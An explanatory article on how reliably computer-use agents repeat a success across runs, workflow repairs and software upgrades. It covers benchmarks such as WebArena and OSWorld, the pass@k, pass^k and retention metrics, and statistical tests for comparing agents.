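# Reliability of computer-use agents across repeated runs, repairs and software upgrades

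## What does it mean for a computer-use agent to stay reliable?

A computer-use agent is a language-model system that completes tasks by reading a program's interface and then clicking, typing or running browser code. Conventional automation instead controls the program through an API, a documented set of commands that its maker provides for other software. Developers often prefer an API where one exists, but many real workflows depend on the interface itself (El Hattami, Chapados and Pal, *SKILL.nb*, 2026), and an agent is the obvious way to automate those.

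Published scores for computer-use agents mostly give the share of tasks that an agent completes in a single attempt, or in the best of several. Someone who hands over a weekly chore wants to know whether the agent that did it this Monday will do it again next Monday. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) therefore defines reliability as the probability that all *n* runs of the same task succeed, where a run is one attempt from a defined starting state. In the paper's tests on the OSWorld desktop benchmark, Agent S3, a strong agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, attempted each task ten times. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks, but all ten times on only about 36%.

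That definition holds the task fixed and varies only the run. In practice, the agent or its maintainer also rewrites what the agent saved from earlier runs, and the maker of the target program releases new versions. An agent stays reliable in the full sense if a task it once completed still succeeds after any of these changes.

### The agent's loop

The agent works in a cycle. It receives an observation of the current screen, its model chooses an action, the browser or operating system carries out the action, and the agent observes the resulting screen. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) models this as an environment with sets of states, actions and observations, and a transition function that maps a state and an action to the next state. At step *t*, the agent chooses action *a<sub>t</sub>* based on the instruction, the current observation, and its earlier observations and actions.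 An observation shows only part of the state. For example, a web shop's database is part of the state, but the agent sees only the page the shop generates from it. The cycle ends when the agent issues a stop action, with an answer if the task asks for one, or reaches a step limit, which was 30 for the first WebArena agents.

Chance can affect a run through the model or the environment. A language model usually draws each piece of its output at random from a probability distribution, and Zhou and colleagues kept this randomness high in their baseline agents to encourage exploration. They treat the environment as deterministic, so the same click in the same state always has the same effect, whereas Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues allow the effect to vary. Under either assumption, two runs from an identical start can diverge at any step, after which the agent sees a different screen and chooses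 among different actions in each run.

What the agent sees comes in three forms, and developers can combine them:

- **Screenshot.** This is closest to what a person sees. The agent has to find the button in the picture and return its coordinates.
- **Page code.** This is the HTML that the browser arranges into a tree of elements, the Document Object Model or DOM. It contains a great deal that has no bearing on the task, and on real websites it often runs to more than a thousand elements per page.
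- **Accessibility tree.** This is a reduced version of the DOM that keeps the elements which matter for displaying the page, each with its role (a link, a button), its text and a few properties. Desktop systems supply similar trees for ordinary programs.

The choice affects how the agent identifies what to click. In WebArena an agent can give a pair of coordinates or use a number that the environment attaches to each element. For example, `click [1582]` presses the button listed as "[1582] Add to Cart". The environment generates these numbers by walking through the page's tree. A language model can get a number right more easily than coordinates, but both describe the page as it was at that moment. A redesigned page may put the same button somewhere else and give it another number. This is a problem for an agent that reuses a number saved from an earlier run, but not for one that looks at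 the page again before every click.

### What a benchmark task consists of

Researchers test agents on benchmark tasks, each with an instruction in plain language, a starting state, and a checker, which is a program or rule that decides whether the agent succeeded. If the tester doesn't restore the starting state between attempts, the agent faces a different task the second time. Checkers can also mark good work as failed or bad work as done. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) reports a consistent gap between what the checker recorded and what human reviewers saw.

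WebArena is the model for benchmarks with working websites. Zhou and colleagues used open-source software to build a shop, a discussion forum, a copy of the code-hosting site GitLab and a shop's administration pages. They filled these sites with realistic data and added a map and an offline Wikipedia. Everything runs on the tester's own machine in Docker containers, which are self-contained packages that hold a site and its data. To reset a site, the tester deletes its container and starts a new one from the original image, which takes between a few seconds and a minute. Annotators wrote the 812 tasks from 241 templates. The checker accepts any route to the correct outcome. For a question, it compares the agent's answer with a reference answer. For a task that changes something, a short program fetches the relevant page or record and looks for the required content. El Hattami later led a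 revision, WebArena-Verified, which reworded instructions and corrected reference answers. According to *Web$hell* (2026), the revised checker examines the final response and the recorded interactions. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) uses WebArena-Verified.

A benchmark in the style of Mind2Web tests agents on saved pages instead of a working site. For *Mind2Web*, Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) hired workers to propose tasks on 137 popular websites and demonstrate them in a browser, and saved every page along with the worker's action on it. The dataset contains 2,350 tasks of about seven actions each. Each action consists of an element on the page and an operation, such as clicking the element or typing a given text into it. In the test, the agent receives the task, one saved page and the human's earlier actions, and has to predict the next action. A step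 counts as correct only if both element and operation match, and a task counts as solved only if every step is correct. Because each prediction starts from the human's history, the agent never has to deal with the results of its own actions, and a mistake at one step does not affect the next. A valid route can also count as a failure if the worker took a different one.

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on a whole desktop rather than only in a browser. Its 369 tasks run on Ubuntu inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose complete state the tester can save as a snapshot and restore. The programs include Chrome, the Thunderbird mail client, the LibreOffice suite and the image editor GIMP, and about a quarter of the tasks involve more than one application. A setup file specifies which snapshot to restore, which files to download, which programs to open and how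 to arrange the windows, so the agent often starts with work already in progress. Afterwards, a script checks the result by examining evidence such as a saved spreadsheet or the browser's cookies. Thirty of the tasks are deliberately impossible, and the correct response is to say so.

### One merge request and three ways to lose it

One task from WebArena can illustrate the rest of the argument. On GitLab, programmers keep a project's code in branches, parallel versions that they can change independently. A merge request is a proposal to merge one branch into another, and a reviewer is the colleague who should check it first. Task 668, which El Hattami and colleagues use to explain their system, asks the agent to submit a merge request in the project a11yproject.com from the branch "redesign" into "main", with Roshan Jossy as reviewer.

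A person would open the project's page for new merge requests, choose the two branches, continue to the form, pick Jossy as reviewer and submit. GitLab distinguishes the reviewer from the assignee, but the two are easy to confuse because the form has a dropdown for each and both show "Unassigned" until filled in. Suppose an agent creates the right merge request.

In the simplest case, the agent loses that success when the tester runs the same task again. The tester first has to restore GitLab, because the first run created a merge request that would affect the second. The instruction, site and agent are then the same as before, but this time the agent opens the upper dropdown instead of the lower one and makes Jossy the assignee instead of the reviewer. The merge request exists and has the right branches, but the task fails because no reviewer is assigned.

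This can happen to any agent, but it is the typical weakness of one that keeps nothing from its earlier success and has to work out how to fill in the form on every run. If the task took ten decisions, each with a 97% chance of being right, and the agent couldn't recover from any mistake, it would complete the task only about 74% of the time. Real agents notice and correct some of their mistakes, so this estimate is too low as a forecast, but it shows why people would like an agent to keep the steps that worked.

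A stored artefact is anything an agent keeps from past runs to reuse. The simplest kind is a recording. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) built a script that replays the clicks and keystrokes of a successful run without looking at the screen. This can work on a benchmark that returns each task to one fixed starting state, since the same actions from the same state should lead to the same result. Other systems keep something more general. The agent in *SkillWeaver* (2025) turns its experience into small programs that it can call later. Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank extract written workflows and reasoning strategies from past runs and place them in the model's prompt as advice, which the model need not follow exactly. El Hattami and colleagues designed and tested SKILL.nb, which stores a workflow as a notebook that mixes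 written instructions with executable code.

A stored workflow is useful beyond one benchmark task only if it isn't tied to that task's details. A team often opens merge requests but rarely needs to merge "redesign" into "main" again. In the SKILL.nb example, a maintenance step therefore turns the project, source branch, target branch and reviewer into inputs, so that one workflow can serve many requests.

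Sharing a workflow in this way allows the second kind of failure, which is caused by an edit. For example, the workflow might fail on another project because the list of possible reviewers is too long to show at once. The agent repairs the step by changing it to type the first name into the search box and take the top result, which works on that project. But on a11yproject.com, the top result for "Roshan" might be a different Roshan, in which case a request that used to succeed now goes to the wrong colleague. GitLab and the user's request are the same as before, so the failure comes from the edit to the stored workflow, even though there was a good reason to make it.

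WebArena's tasks were written for GitLab 15, and El Hattami and colleagues moved them to versions 16 and 18. The user's goals stay the same between releases, but the page structure, the order of pages and the selectors (expressions that browser code uses to find elements) change. A recorded click may now land on empty space or, worse, on a working button with a different function. An agent that plans afresh doesn't rely on outdated click positions or selectors, but it still has to make sense of the new form.

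### Why a stored workflow needs upkeep

El Hattami and colleagues trace the difficulty to the way a stored workflow combines a procedure with its realisation on a particular interface. For a GitLab merge request, the procedure is to choose the branches, name the reviewer and submit. The realisation includes the selectors and the assumptions about which page follows which. The procedure may well remain valid through several GitLab releases, but the realisation can fail at the next release even if nobody has changed the workflow.

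Ordinary code also depends on things that other people change, and El Hattami and colleagues propose remedies from software maintenance. They suggest keeping numbered versions so that a bad edit to the reviewer step can be undone, testing each repair on requests that used to work as well as on the one that failed before accepting it, and retiring a workflow when its assumptions no longer hold. An agent that makes a new plan for each run doesn't need to maintain its plans this way, because it discards them afterwards.

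Stored workflows are harder to maintain for web pages than for most other software. A company can often keep using an old version of a desktop program until it is ready to upgrade, and API makers typically announce changes that will break other people's code. A website's owner can rearrange a form overnight without notifying anyone who automated it. Whoever stores a workflow therefore has to decide how much of each step to write as code. Code repeats a step the same way each time but can break when the page changes. Written guidance lets the agent adapt, but the agent may then choose the wrong dropdown. Opening GitLab's page for new merge requests at its known address suits code, but it is harder to decide whether code should also fill in the reviewer field.

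## How is success over repeated runs measured?

One correct merge request is weak evidence that the agent will create the next one correctly, so a tester resets GitLab, runs the task several more times and counts the successes. Researchers turn these counts into a score in two main ways, and the same agent can score high on one and low on the other.

### At least once, or every time

The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* runs of a task succeeds, averaged over tasks. It comes from research on code generation, where a developer can produce several candidate programs, test them all and keep one that works. This approach doesn't suit merge requests, because an agent that assigns the right reviewer in only one of four attempts has also sent out three bad requests.

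Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed pass^k (read "pass hat k") for work of this kind. It is the chance that all *k* runs of a task succeed, again averaged over tasks. Their benchmark tests customer-service agents. A language model plays the customer, and the agent changes orders or flight bookings through software tools. The checker compares the final database with the only correct outcome and checks that the agent told the customer the necessary facts. Every run of a task starts from the same database and the same instructions to the simulated customer, so the runs differ only in what the two models write.

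When *k* = 1, both measures equal the average success rate. As *k* grows, pass@k rises or stays level, while pass^k falls or stays level.

To estimate them, the tester runs each task *n* times and counts *c* successes. There are C(*n*, *k*) ways to pick *k* of the *n* runs, and C(*c*, *k*) of those picks contain nothing but successes. Yao and colleagues therefore use:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

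pass@k = 1 − average over tasks of C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

If an agent succeeds in three of four runs of a task, three of the six possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 3/6, or 50%. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. If each run succeeds independently with probability *p*, each pair has a *p*² chance of containing two successes, so the share of such pairs averages *p*².

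Squaring the observed rate instead gives 0.75², or 56%. This method gives values that are too high on average, because an overestimate of *p* raises the square by more than an equal underestimate lowers it. For pass@k, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that putting the observed success rate into 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>k</sup> gives consistently low values. An unbiased estimate requires at least *k* runs per task.

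Two hypothetical agents show how much the measures can differ. Both attempt the same ten tasks and have an average success rate of 60%. Agent A always solves six of the tasks and never solves the other four. Agent B solves each of the ten with probability 0.6, independently on every run.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success (pass^1) | 60% | 60% |
| pass@4 | 60% | 97% |
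| pass^4 | 60% | 13% |
| Retention over three further runs | 100% | 22% |

Agent A is easy to work with because its owner can give it the six tasks and do the other four by hand. Agent B can fail any task on a given run, although it will eventually complete almost every task if the owner keeps trying.

Real agents fall in between. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model when Yao and colleagues ran their tests, averaged about 61% on the retail tasks and had a pass^8 of about 25%. If it had solved every task with the same 61% probability, its pass^8 would have been only 2%, so it must have been dependable on some tasks and erratic on others. Newer models still show a gap between average and repeated success. *E-Bench* (2026) tests tool-using agents on changes to product data and gives no credit for partly correct results. Its best model, Kimi-K3, averaged 73.8%, succeeding at least once in three runs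 on 87.6% of tasks (pass@3) and in all three on 58.8% (pass^3). It led GPT-5.5 by 4.7 points on pass@3 but by only 1.2 on pass^3, so its advantage is much smaller for a buyer who needs consistency.

### Retention and lucky first runs

Retention is the share of initially solved tasks that the agent solves again in every one of a fixed number of later runs. El Hattami and colleagues call it reuse consistency and use three later runs. It is the natural measure for someone who has seen an agent complete a task and wants to know whether to keep giving it that task.

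For an agent that stores nothing, retention follows directly from pass^k. Suppose the agent solves task *x* with probability *p<sub>x</sub>* on every run, independently. It then solves the task on the first run with probability *p<sub>x</sub>*, and on the first run and all *m* further runs with probability *p<sub>x</sub>*<sup>m+1</sup>. Averaged over tasks, the first quantity is pass^1, the share of tasks expected to enter the initially solved group. The second is pass^(m+1), the share expected to enter the group and survive every further run. Dividing gives:

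retention over *m* further runs = pass^(m+1) / pass^1

For agent B this ratio is 0.6<sup>4</sup> / 0.6, or about 22%. For Kimi-K3 on *E-Bench* it is 58.8 / 73.8, which implies that about 80% of the tasks it solves once would succeed in both of two further runs. On a small set of tasks, measured retention will vary around this ratio.

In *SEATauBench*, Nguyen, Adila and colleagues (2026) use the same ratio to measure robustness, though they define it in words as the probability that all trials succeed, which is only the numerator. They translated a successor of τ-bench into five languages spoken in Southeast Asia and ran each task three times. When the conversation, tools and data were all in the target language, Kimi-K2.5 had the highest average success of three models (0.61) but the lowest ratio (0.59). Qwen3-235B solved the fewest tasks but had the highest ratio (0.63). A difference of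 0.04 from three runs per task is too small to rank the models, but the results do show that a model with higher average success need not have a higher ratio.

Retention alone can mislead when comparing agents because each agent's rate is based on a different set of tasks. In El Hattami and colleagues' comparison, each method's retention is a share of the tasks that it solved in its first round. An agent that solves two easy tasks out of ten and keeps solving both has a retention of 100%. An agent that solves eight and keeps solving six has a retention of only 75%, although it is dependable on three times as many tasks. Multiplying retention by the initial success rate gives the share of all tasks that each agent keeps solving, which is 20% for the first agent and 60% for the second.

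Another difficulty is that the "initially solved" tasks are selected by the result of a single run, so they can include some that the agent solved by luck. Suppose there are 100 tasks, and the agent has a 0.9 probability of solving each of 40 easier ones and a 0.3 probability of solving each of 60 harder ones. On the first run it will solve, on average, 36 of the easier tasks and 18 of the harder ones, or 54 in all. About a third of its successes will therefore be on tasks that it usually fails.

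The tester then runs all 100 tasks again with the same agent on the same site. Of the 54 tasks solved the first time, about 38 succeed and 16 fail. About 16 of the 46 that failed the first time now succeed, so the total is still 54. Over three further runs, only about half of the initially solved tasks succeed every time. Someone who looked only at those tasks might conclude that the agent had got worse, even though its chance of success on each task had not changed.

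Retention below 100% therefore does not prove decay, because the tester produced the initial 100% by leaving out the failures. Decay would appear as a trend among the later runs. In this example, about 70% of the initially solved tasks succeed on each of the second, third and fourth runs, counted separately. A drop from 70% on the second run to 55% on the fourth would be reason to suspect a change. Rerunning the initially failed tasks is another safeguard because it shows gains as well as losses.

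The ratio also gives a baseline for agents that store workflows. If an agent would retain 50% without its store, according to this formula, but retains 80% with it, the store has probably helped. El Hattami and colleagues don't provide this baseline. They left CodeAct, the only method they compared that keeps nothing between tasks, out of the repeated runs because it had no stored state to test. The formula also applies only when all runs take place under the same conditions, but the study's later runs start from different pages and use reworded instructions. A failure may therefore come from the new wording rather than from chance or a fault in the stored workflow.

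### How much a percentage can be trusted

Suppose that nine of ten initially solved tasks remain solved, for a retention of 90%. Ten tasks are too few to estimate the true rate precisely, so the tester wants a range of plausible values. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. The simplest textbook version extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed rate *p̂*, where the standard error is √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*) and *n* is the number of tasks. Here it runs from 71% to 109%, although a rate can't exceed 100%. If all ten tasks remained solved, the interval would have zero width, which would wrongly imply that ten tasks are enough to prove the agent never fails.

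The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It contains every candidate rate *p* for which the observed rate would lie within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error computed from the candidate *p* instead of from *p̂*. Solving for the two end points, with *z* = 1.96, gives:

( *p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

For nine successes out of ten, the interval is 60% to 98%. For ten out of ten, it is 72% to 100%, so an agent that succeeds on all ten tasks could still have a failure rate as high as 28%.

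El Hattami and colleagues report Wilson intervals for their success rates and use a one-sided version in their system, SKILL.nb. The system decides when to store, rewrite or retire a workflow by comparing evidence from past runs with a threshold. It accepts a threshold only if the upper Wilson bound on the rate of harmful decisions in past logs is at most 5%. This prevents it from accepting a threshold that appears safe only because there are few logged cases. With no harmful decisions in ten cases, the bound is still about 21%, and a threshold needs at least 52 cases without a harmful decision to qualify.

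Testers can easily make a Wilson interval too narrow by counting runs when they should count tasks. Agent A gets the same result every time it repeats a task, so if it attempts its ten tasks four times each, it succeeds in 24 of 40 runs. The formula with *n* = 40 gives an interval of 45% to 74%. But the tester still has only ten observations for predicting success on other tasks of the same kind, so the proper interval is 31% to 83%.

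### Comparing two agents task by task

In El Hattami and colleagues' first round, SKILL.nb solved 53.7% of the 812 WebArena-Verified tasks (interval 50.3% to 57.1%), and ReasoningBank solved 49.8% (interval 46.3% to 53.2%). Because both systems attempted the same tasks, a paired test can still assess whether the difference is due to chance, even though the intervals overlap. The test uses only the tasks on which the two systems' results differed.

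In a hypothetical example, a maintainer runs each of ten tasks four times, rewrites the agent's prompt, and then runs each task four more times.

| Task | Successes before | Successes after | Difference | Rank of difference | Solved in all four runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | – | before and after |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | −1 | 3 | before only |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | −1 | 3 | before only |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | −1 | 3 | before only |
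| 5 | 4 | 2 | −2 | 6 | before only |
| 6 | 3 | 4 | +1 | 3 | after only |
| 7 | 2 | 3 | +1 | 3 | neither |
| 8 | 0 | 3 | +3 | 7 | neither |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | neither |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | neither |

The agent succeeds in 26 of 40 runs both before and after the change, so its average success rate stays at 65%. But pass^4, the share of tasks it completes in all four runs, falls from 50% to 20%, so the maintainer can now rely on it for two tasks instead of five.

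McNemar's test examines changes of category. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues sort tasks by whether the agent solved them in every run, and let *b* be the number of tasks that enter this group and *c* the number that leave it. Here *b* = 1 (task 6) and *c* = 4 (tasks 2 to 5). If the new prompt made no difference, a task that changes category would be as likely to go one way as the other. The test statistic measures the imbalance:

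χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = 9/5 = 1.8

The value of 1.8 is not significant at the usual 5% level, which requires more than 3.84. With only five changes, the formula also understates the p-value (the probability of an imbalance at least this large if the prompt made no difference). It gives 0.18, but the exact probability is 0.375, the chance that five fair coin tosses split four to one or more unevenly. El Hattami and colleagues use a corrected version that subtracts one from the difference before squaring. This gives a χ² of 0.8 and a p-value of 0.37, very close to the exact one. The maintainer has reason to suspect that the prompt made a difference but needs more tasks to tell. The same pattern in 100 tasks, with ten gains and forty losses, would give an uncorrected χ² of 18 and leave almost no doubt.

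The Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses the size of each change as well as its direction. The maintainer drops the tasks with no change and ranks the rest by the size of the difference, ignoring the sign. Five differences have size 1, so they share ranks 1 to 5 and each gets the average rank of 3. The difference of 2 gets rank 6 and the difference of 3 gets rank 7. The ranks of the improvements add up to 3 + 3 + 7 = 13. All seven ranks add up to 28, so a prompt with no effect would give 14 on average. The result of 13 is close to that, so this test shows no evidence of a change.

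The results differ because of tasks like number 8. Its rise from no successes to three counts more than any other change in the Wilcoxon test but doesn't count in McNemar's, because the agent still doesn't solve the task every time. The Wilcoxon result is useful to a developer who wants to know whether the agent is improving, while McNemar's count matters more to an owner who has handed tasks 2 to 5 over to the agent.

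Even that count can mislead if the tester publishes only the difference, *b* − *c*, as Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues do in their results tables. A value of zero could mean that no task changed category, or that fifty became dependable while fifty others stopped being so, which would matter a great deal to anyone relying on the second fifty. It is better to give both numbers. But both include tasks that changed category by chance, so only the imbalance between them is evidence that the change had an effect. For example, an agent that solves a task 90% of the time will succeed in all four runs about 66% of the time, so the task will change category between two identical tests about 45% of the time.

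For SKILL.nb and ReasoningBank, the corrected McNemar test on single runs gives a p-value of 0.029, so the difference is significant when results are paired by task, even though the intervals overlap. The published rates and p-value together imply that SKILL.nb alone solved roughly 117 tasks and ReasoningBank alone solved roughly 85. The systems therefore had different results on about 200 tasks, with SKILL.nb ahead by 32. The test also assumes that the tasks are independent, which is doubtful because both systems learned as they went and met the tasks in the same order. A bad lesson stored early could have caused failures on several later tasks. El Hattami and colleagues tried no other orders and caution that their results hold only for the ones they used.

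### How many runs a comparison needs

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much an average success rate varies by chance alone. They tested coding agents on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which the agent must fix a reported problem in a software project and automated tests check the fix. They combined three models with two scaffolds, the programs that connect a model to its tools, and two settings for the randomness of the model's output. Each of the twelve combinations attempted all 500 tasks ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs.

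The best and worst of the ten passes through the benchmark differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination of model and scaffold. For example, the model DeepSWE-preview on the scaffold nano-agent scored 28.8% on its worst pass and 32.4% on its best. A developer who tested an old version and a new version on one pass each could therefore measure a 3.6-point improvement by chance, even if the new version was no better.

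Setting the temperature to zero does not fully remove the variation between runs. At that setting, a model should always choose the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word) and so repeat itself exactly. In practice, the calculations still vary slightly with rounding, the hardware and the way a server groups requests, which can change the choice when two tokens are almost equally probable. Qwen3-32B's scores on the R2E-Gym scaffold ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% at temperature zero. In one pair of its runs on nano-agent, the output was identical for 93 tokens before the plans diverged. One run planned to search for a particular piece of code, searched a single file and eventually put its fix in the wrong place. The other planned to check the project's source, searched the whole directory and solved the task. A temperature of zero can also lower scores, as it did for DeepSWE-preview,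 whose average on nano-agent fell from 31.4% to 20.4%.

The same data give a sense of how much retention chance can take away. On R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4%, with a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. By the formula above, its retention over four further runs would be about 45%. Devstral-2 on nano-agent averaged 63.5% with a pass^5 of 49.1%, which implies about 77%. These agents stored nothing between runs and the tasks stayed the same, so the losses can't be due to outdated workflows or a changed interface. (The paper's introduction and conclusion give 24.9 points as the largest gap between optimistic and pessimistic scores. That is actually the largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5. For DeepSWE-preview alone, pass@5 and pass^5 are 37.4 points apart.)

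How many passes a comparison needs depends on the difference Δ that the tester wants to detect and on σ, the standard deviation of the score from one pass to the next. Bjarnason and colleagues use the standard formula for comparing two averages:

passes per agent ≥ 2 × ( (*z*<sub>α/2</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>) × σ / Δ )²

The two *z* values depend on how much risk of error the tester accepts, and are 1.96 and 0.84 for a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The median σ in the experiments was 1.5 points, so detecting a difference of 2 points requires 2 × (2.8 × 1.5 / 2)² passes per agent, or nine after rounding up. A difference of 1 point requires 36 passes, because halving the difference quadruples the number needed. Two passes are enough for a difference of 5 points, and one for a difference of 10.

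These numbers apply to a benchmark of 500 tasks. With 125 tasks of the same kind, σ would double, and detecting a difference of 2 points would take 36 passes instead of nine. The numbers also concern only the average. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend reporting pass@k and pass^k alongside it, and the maintainer with the new prompt would need them. If the true average is 65% before and after the change, more passes will only confirm that the average hasn't changed, even though the agent may no longer reliably solve four of the five tasks it used to solve every time.

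## How often do agents repeat a success, and why do they fail to?

In the ten-run test of Agent S3 with GPT-5, the agent solved about 36% of OSWorld's desktop tasks in every run and about 22% in none. The other 42% were flaky tasks, which the agent solved in some runs and failed in others under the same conditions. Someone who sees the agent succeed once at a flaky task might hand that task over to it and only later find out that it sometimes fails.

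Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also ran three agents three times each on 361 OSWorld tasks. The table gives the average success and pass^3 they measured. The last column gives the implied retention, which is pass^3 divided by average success.

| Model | Average success (pass^1) | Solved in all three runs (pass^3) | Implied retention over two further runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025), on Agent S3 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 79% |
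| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | 70.2% | 61.2% | 87% |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | 50.8% | 35.7% | 70% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved the most tasks and would also repeat the largest share of its successes, while Kimi K2.5 would fail to repeat about three in ten. All three models now have newer versions, so these rates describe agents of 2025 and early 2026.

The losses slow as the runs accumulate. About 79% of GPT-5's successes were repeated in both of the next two runs. Dividing the 36% from the ten-run test by the 57.6% average implies that about 63% would be repeated in all of the next nine. A task it had solved three times in a row therefore had roughly a four in five chance of succeeding in all of the next seven runs. These estimates are rough because they combine two sets of runs, but they suggest that two extra trial runs are worth doing before handing over a task, because they expose many unreliable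 tasks.

### The same score from different tasks

An agent can get the same score twice while solving different tasks. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on single parts of a web page, such as a date picker, a slider or a table with filters. People need a median of two steps for these tasks, so there are few opportunities to go wrong. Four models attempted 278 of the tasks twice. GPT-5 mini, working only from screenshots and clicking by coordinates, scored 52.5% both times, but the result changed on 17.3% of the tasks.

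GPT-5 mini's outcome changed on 48 tasks between the first and second runs, with 24 going from success to failure and 24 from failure to success. It solved 146 tasks in the first run and 122 of those again in the second, so its retention was about 84%.

The other combinations of model and interface were steadier, with 2.5% to 13.7% of tasks changing result. The steadiest was Gemini 3 Flash with Browser-Use, a framework that gives the model the page's structure as well as a screenshot. For all four models, results changed less often with Browser-Use than with screenshots alone. Part of this difference arises because an agent that passes 95% of tasks has few failures that could turn into successes. Browser-Use also allows up to four actions per turn, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of seeing the page's structure.

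Many of the results that changed involved sliders and dragging. In one failed task, GPT-5.4 mini had to drag a bar to 42%, but the bar was only about 100 pixels wide, so each pixel equalled about one percentage point. The agent found the right bar, moved it in smaller and smaller steps, and ran out of time at about 28%. When the mouse must land within a few pixels of a target, a small difference in one action can decide whether the agent succeeds.

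WebArena scores vary between runs too. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran an agent without memory through all 812 WebArena tasks three times, as a baseline for agents with memory. The agent used GPT-5-mini and averaged 54.8%. On the 180 GitLab tasks, its best and worst runs differed by 4.4 percentage points, or eight tasks, so at least eight tasks changed result between those two runs, and possibly many more. The gaps for the shop, forum, map, administration pages and tasks across several sites ranged from 2.1 to 3.8 points.

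### Early choices in long tasks

Longer tasks leave more room for two runs to diverge. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 106 office tasks on 23 open-source business programs, including ones for accounting, customer records and staff management. Most of the tasks take more than 100 steps, and nearly all involve at least two programs. No model fully completed more than four tasks, which is too few to measure how often agents repeat a success. The benchmark also gives partial scores, which can differ greatly between runs of the same task.

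Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted a task about a staff grievance three times and earned 0%, 21% and 68% of the available points. In the best run, it completed everything in the personnel system, recorded two expenses and created three follow-up tasks, but failed to set up an event in the ticketing program. On another task, processing an expense claim, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 80%, 70% and 10%. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro was consistent but poor, scoring 10% all three times.

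Shi and colleagues attribute the variation to choices early in a run. A small random difference in the model's output can change which program the agent opens first, how it reads an unclear form field, or whether it retries a failed step. If the agent then uses 50 steps on an approach that doesn't work, it may have too few left to finish. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from reading the logs of particular tasks. A stronger test would be to restart many runs from the same intermediate point and measure how much of the variation remained.

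They also took each task's best partial score from three attempts and averaged these scores over all tasks. Across four models, this average was about 8 points higher than the average for a single attempt. Repeated attempts therefore help, but someone has to identify the best one.

### Testing the possible causes

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested three explanations for unreliability: randomness in the model or the environment, incomplete instructions, and plans that change from one run to the next. For each, they changed one part of the setup and counted how many tasks entered or left the group that the agent solved in all three runs. The table gives the net change, with an asterisk if it was significant at the 5% level under McNemar's test.

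| What changed | Comparison | Net change in tasks solved in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic decoding | Random decoding | Qwen −20\*, OpenCUA +20\*, UI-TARS +19\* |
| Deterministic decoding and a fixed plan | Random decoding | Qwen −1, OpenCUA +23\*, UI-TARS +14\* |
| Cosmetic changes to the desktop | Unchanged desktop | GPT-5 −10, Claude −20\*, Kimi −1 |
| Clarified instructions | Original instructions | GPT-5 +48\*, Claude +22\*, Kimi +9 |
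| Retries after being told only "failed" | Original instructions | GPT-5 +41\*, Claude +20\*, Kimi +50\* |
| Retries with feedback from a simulated user | Original instructions | GPT-5 +68\*, Claude +34\*, Kimi +100\* |
| Plan from earlier runs | Clarified instructions | GPT-5 +15, Claude −15\*, Kimi +19\* |
| The same plan after another round of revision | Clarified instructions | GPT-5 +27\*, Claude −4, Kimi +15 |

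Most of these counts match the published percentages. The exceptions include GPT-5's counts, which differ from its percentages by about four tasks in every comparison with its original baseline. For UI-TARS with a fixed plan, the percentages imply a gain of about 6 tasks, not 14, so that result is less certain than its asterisk suggests.

### Removing the randomness

To reduce randomness in the model's output, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested deterministic decoding, with the temperature set to zero, on three smaller open models, Qwen3-VL-8B, OpenCUA and UI-TARS-1.5-7B. They also used batch-invariant inference, which prevents other requests on the same server from affecting the output. OpenCUA and UI-TARS became more reliable, but Qwen became less reliable.

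Deterministic decoding can have either effect because, if nothing else varies, the agent takes its most probable route on every run. It then either always solves a given task or always fails it. A model should gain if its most probable routes are mostly right and lose if they are mostly wrong. The averages fit this account. OpenCUA's rose from 22.6% to 25.9% and UI-TARS's from 25.3% to 29.0%, while Qwen's fell from 32.9% to 29.3%.

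For Qwen, though, this can't be the whole explanation. Without random output, it solved only 16.6% of tasks in all three runs, compared with 22.2% with random output. If the three runs without random output had been identical, Qwen would have solved the same 29.3% of tasks every time. The runs must still have diverged, probably because of differences in what appeared on the screen or when it appeared.

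Ye and colleagues found a difference of this kind in WebArena, where the map site doesn't always load in time. An agent that needs the distance between two places may then estimate it with a formula instead, which occasionally produces an acceptable answer. Restoring a site's data doesn't control how quickly its pages load, although Zhou and colleagues treat WebArena as deterministic. Similarly, starting every SaaS-Bench run from the same state doesn't guarantee the same timing afterwards, so it doesn't rule out the environment as a cause of variation between runs, although Shi and colleagues argue that it does.

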